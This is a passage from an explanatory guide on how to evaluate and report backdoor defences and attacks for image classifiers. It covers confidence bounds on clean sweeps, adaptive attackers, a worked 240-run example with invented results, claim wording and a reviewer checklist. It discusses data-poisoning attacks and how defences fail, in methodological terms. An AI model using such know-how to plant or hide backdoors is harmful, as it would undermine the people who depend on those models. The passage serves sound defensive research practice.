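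| Item | Abad and colleagues | BackdoorBench | NeurIPS checklist | NIST on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Every paper | Supplied | Encouraged | Not covered |
| Compute | Running time against no defence | Not among its metrics | Per run, in total and for failed runs | Not covered |
| Models with no backdoor | Yes | Poisoning rate can't be zero | Not covered | Not covered |
| Repeated runs | Average and spread | One seed for the 2022 results | Error bars, with the source of variation | Not covered |
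| Attacker who knows the defence | Always | Published attacks only | Not covered | Researchers should attack their own defence |

Standards from 2026 do little to fill the gaps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces a draft about language models. NIST (2026) took comments until October on a more general draft framework for AI evaluation. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes adversarial testing and the interpretation of results, the two things a backdoor paper most needs help with. ETSI (2026), the European telecoms standards body, released security requirements for AI systems that list data poisoning as a risk. However, the scope published in ISS's *SRPS ETSI EN 304 223 V2.1.1:2026* (2026) excludes academics who build and test systems only for research.

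### What a clean sweep shows

Suppose a defence passes every attack in a test of eleven, as I-BAU did in its own paper. If the defence fails on a share p of all attacks, and the eleven are a random sample of them, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹¹. The largest p that would still give a clean sweep at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most 24%, so the result is compatible with a defence that fails on nearly one attack in four.

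| Attacks passed, with no failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even the 24% is too low, because it assumes that attacks are drawn at random. Researchers pick ones that are well known, have working code or suit their method. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions like this one. Attacks also fall into groups of similar methods. Seven of I-BAU's eleven added a fixed pattern to the image, and the team tested all seven on the same small network. If the eleven amount to about five different kinds of attack, the 45% in the first row is closer to the truth.

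Later results suggest the sample was unrepresentative. In the 2026 tests, I-BAU failed badly on three of eight attacks. If the true failure rate were 3/8, a random sample of eleven attacks would contain no failures less than 1% of the time. But the two evaluations used different attacks and networks, and the 2026 attacks weren't a random sample either, so 3/8 is no better as an estimate of I-BAU's failure rate.

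### Why passed attacks don't limit an attacker who chooses

A failure rate measures how often a defence fails against randomly chosen attacks, but a real attacker looks for one that works. If a defence stops 999 of 1,000 possible attacks, a test of eleven random attacks would miss the exception 98.9% of the time, and a test of 299 would miss it 70% of the time. The failure rate is only 0.1%, yet an attacker who finds the exception succeeds whenever they use it. They can also invent an attack that wasn't among the 1,000.

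A defence can therefore pass any number of test attacks and still fail against such an attacker. Theory gives no general guarantee either. NIST describes a result that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. A paper that claims its defence removes any backdoor should therefore state the assumption behind that claim.

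An evaluator can report how hard someone tried to break the defence. As a toy model, suppose each new attack design independently has a 2% chance of breaking it. An evaluator who tries 30 designs has a 55% chance of finding no successful attack, while an attacker who tries 200 has a 98% chance of finding at least one. Real attackers should do better because they learn from their failures. "No attack succeeded" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the evaluator tried three designs or 300. NIST still sees value in such testing, because it can close off many routes of attack and make success too much trouble for some attackers.

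### Reporting the 240-run example

The table uses invented results to show how the evaluator might report the example evaluation. A cell passes if, for every seed, the defence brings ASR to within five points of an unpoisoned model's. The evaluator set this threshold and a four-hour limit for each repair before the first run.

| Part of the evaluation | Passed | Failed | Timed out | Not run | Average ASR, finished cells | Worst cell | Attacker effort |
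|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main plan, 32 cells | 25 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 11.9% | 93% | Published attacks, unmodified |
| Cells close to a failure, 16 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 4 | Not averaged | 95% | Published attacks, unmodified |
| Several backdoors in one model, 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17% | 58% | Published attacks, unmodified |
| Attack designed against the defence, 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Not averaged | 88% | 30 trial runs, then 18 with the design frozen; 38 GPU-hours and two weeks of one person's time |

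Both timeouts were on ViT-B/16 with Tiny ImageNet. Counting those two cells at their pre-defence ASR of 98% raises the main plan's average from 11.9% to 17.4%. Both averages belong in the paper. The worst cell, SIG on VGG-19 with GTSRB, needs its own column because readers can't infer its 93% ASR from either average.

The reasons for missing cells matter too. The evaluator skipped one cell in the main plan because Narcissus, with only 25 poisoned images, never produced a working backdoor to repair. The four cells missing from the second row are a bigger concern, because timeouts used up the hours set aside for them and they might have contained more failures. The evaluator gives no average for that row because they chose its cells for being near a failure.

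The 36 runs on unpoisoned models go on a separate line of the paper. Three of them timed out, again on ViT-B/16 with Tiny ImageNet. In the other 33, the defence lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average and by 9.4 points in the worst pairing of architecture and dataset.

### Three versions of a defence claim

Here is a claim that is too strong for these results:

> Our defence removes backdoors from image classifiers.

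"Our defence reduces average ASR to 11.9% against state-of-the-art attacks" is accurate about the finished cells but too strong, because a reader would take it to mean that the backdoor is mostly gone in every case. Four cells of the main plan contradict that reading, and so does the attack designed against the defence.

This version is defensible:

> We tested the defence at one setting against eight published attacks, on four architectures and three datasets. It brought ASR to within five points of an unpoisoned model's in 25 of the 31 cells where the attack worked. In the four cells where the defence failed, ASR stayed as high as 93%. The defence did not finish within four hours on ViT-B/16 with Tiny ImageNet. One of us designed an attack against the defence in two weeks, and that attack survived in two of six cells. Repairing an unpoisoned model reduced its accuracy by 3.1 points on average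 and 9.4 at worst.

That is too long for most abstracts. A shorter form would be "The defence stopped eight published attacks in most of the settings we tested, but did not reliably stop an attacker who knew about it."

A third version is too weak:

> Our defence shows promise against some backdoor attacks in certain settings.

Nobody could disprove this claim, and it would be just as true of plain fine-tuning. It leaves out the 25 successes as well as the failures, so a defender with a ResNet-18 and a suspected BadNets backdoor learns nothing from it.

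The evaluator should also avoid attributing the failures to one cause without enough evidence. Suppose three of the four were on VGG-19, and two of those three also used Tiny ImageNet. The main plan runs too few cells to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the dataset, so the report should not conclude that the defence works except on VGG-19. The extra cells near each failure might separate the two effects, but four of those cells never ran.

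### An attack paper that says it resists I-BAU

Suppose an attack author has trained three ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, run I-BAU on them at its default settings, and found that ASR is still 91%. The claim "Our attack resists unlearning-based defences" would be much too strong, because I-BAU is only one such defence and others can succeed where it fails, as SAU did against Narcissus. "Our attack resists I-BAU" is also too strong, since the author has tried only one architecture and one version of the defence, and the default settings differ between versions.

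A defensible claim would be:

> On ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, our attack kept an ASR of 91% after I-BAU with BackdoorBench's default settings and a 5% clean set (three models). In the same set-up, I-BAU cut the ASR of BadNets to 2%. We did not tune I-BAU or test other architectures.

The sentence about BadNets matters because, if I-BAU had failed there too, the most likely explanation would be that the defence was run badly. "I-BAU may be less effective against our attack in some cases" is too weak, because it leaves out the 91% and the conditions needed to reproduce it.

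The author can support a stronger claim with fairly little extra compute. At the illustrative times used earlier, trying 15 combinations of I-BAU's settings on one model takes 4.5 GPU-hours, about the same as three models of a second architecture. The author should report the combination that weakens the attack most, even though a real defender couldn't identify it without the trigger. If the attack survives that combination, the claim no longer depends on I-BAU's default settings.

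Results on a single dataset are a weak basis for general claims about an attack. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, tested ten attacks on ResNet-18. With 0.3% of the training data poisoned, Narcissus had an ASR of 98.9% on CIFAR-10, 33.1% on CIFAR-100 and 13.6% on Imagenette, a small dataset of larger photographs. Poisoning more data didn't always raise the ASR. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch reached 92.2% at a 0.3% poisoning rate but only 30.1% at 5%. The choice of training checkpoint can also matter, so *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), a benchmark for models that several organisations train together, recommends reporting attack results across seeds and training epochs rather than only at the end of training.

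Surviving I-BAU doesn't make an attack stealthy either. Tajalli and colleagues point out that an attack can evade a defence and still leave measurable traces. Abad and colleagues list Grond as stealthy in the image, the features and the weights, but Tajalli and colleagues found that clean-label attacks, including Grond, change the image a lot. An author who claims stealth should say whether they measured it in the image, the features or the weights, and whether they used the training images or the triggered test images, because some attacks use a weaker trigger in training.

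### A checklist for reviewers

The questions below are ordered by how much omitting each one damages a defence claim, starting with the most damaging. The last column estimates the extra compute in the 240-run example, using the same illustrative times.

| | Question | What the claim loses without it | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the paper give ASR before and after the defence, and clean accuracy too? | Everything. The attack may never have worked, or the defence may have ruined the model | Almost none |
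| 2 | Does the claim stay within the attacks, architectures, datasets and settings tested? | Any support for the part that goes beyond them | None |
| 3 | Does the paper count failed, timed-out and missing cells, and give the worst one? | The average, which may cover mostly easy cells | None |
| 4 | Did the authors attack their own defence, and do they say how hard they tried? | Any claim about an attacker who has read the paper | 38 |
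| 5 | Did the authors tune rival methods as carefully as their own? | The comparison with those rivals | 72 |
| 6 | Could a defender choose the settings and the stopping point without knowing the trigger? | Its relevance to practice, since the results are a best case | None |
| 7 | Did the authors run the defence on unpoisoned models? | The explanation of any lost accuracy | 53 |
| 8 | Did they repeat runs with newly trained models? | Claims about particular cells | 93 |
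| 9 | Does the paper give running times and total compute? | Claims that the method is fast or practical | None |
| 10 | Is the code public? | The chance for others to check the rest | None |

Some of this order is a matter of judgement. Repeats would rank higher for a defence such as Neural Cleanse, which works only in some runs. For an attack paper, question 5 belongs near the top, because beating a badly run defence is not evidence of a strong attack. Code comes last only because results can be right without it.

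### Do these demands shut out small laboratories?

A small group could reasonably object that only a rich laboratory can follow this practice. Abad and colleagues used up a year's computing credit for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. NIST accepts that attacking one's own defence is often difficult and slow, and that measuring accuracy and robustness together takes more resources. If reviewers expected every paper to cover the whole grid, many groups would have to stop working on backdoors.

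The checklist requires much less compute than that. Half of its questions need no extra compute, the first needs almost none, and the other four add about 256 GPU-hours. Running each cell of the main plan once takes another 47, for a total of about 303, or 13 days on a single GPU. These figures are averages, and a study of ImageNet-1K or of large language models would need far more. But a group that lacks the compute for a test can leave out the claim that depends on it. For example, a paper that tests only CIFAR-10 can still be sound if it limits its claims to CIFAR-10.

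Conference rules already allow for this, at least on paper. The NeurIPS checklist lets authors answer "no" if they justify it, for example because error bars would take too much compute. Under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for papers on evaluation, reviewers should reward authors who are open about limitations. The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for the main track also have a category for ideas too large to validate in one paper, but a modest improvement to an existing defence would be unlikely to qualify, because the category sets a high bar for novelty and still requires strong support for the claims.

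Two parts of the objection still hold. First, designing an attack against one's own defence takes weeks of skilled work, and cheaper GPUs don't change that. A group without the time can publish its repaired models and code so that others can attack them, and say that nobody has yet. Second, a reviewer who rewards breadth will prefer a rival's claim to stop all backdoors over a careful claim about 31 cells. Careful wording puts small groups at less of a disadvantage if reviewers check broad claims hardest, and those claims will often come from the groups with the most compute to support them.
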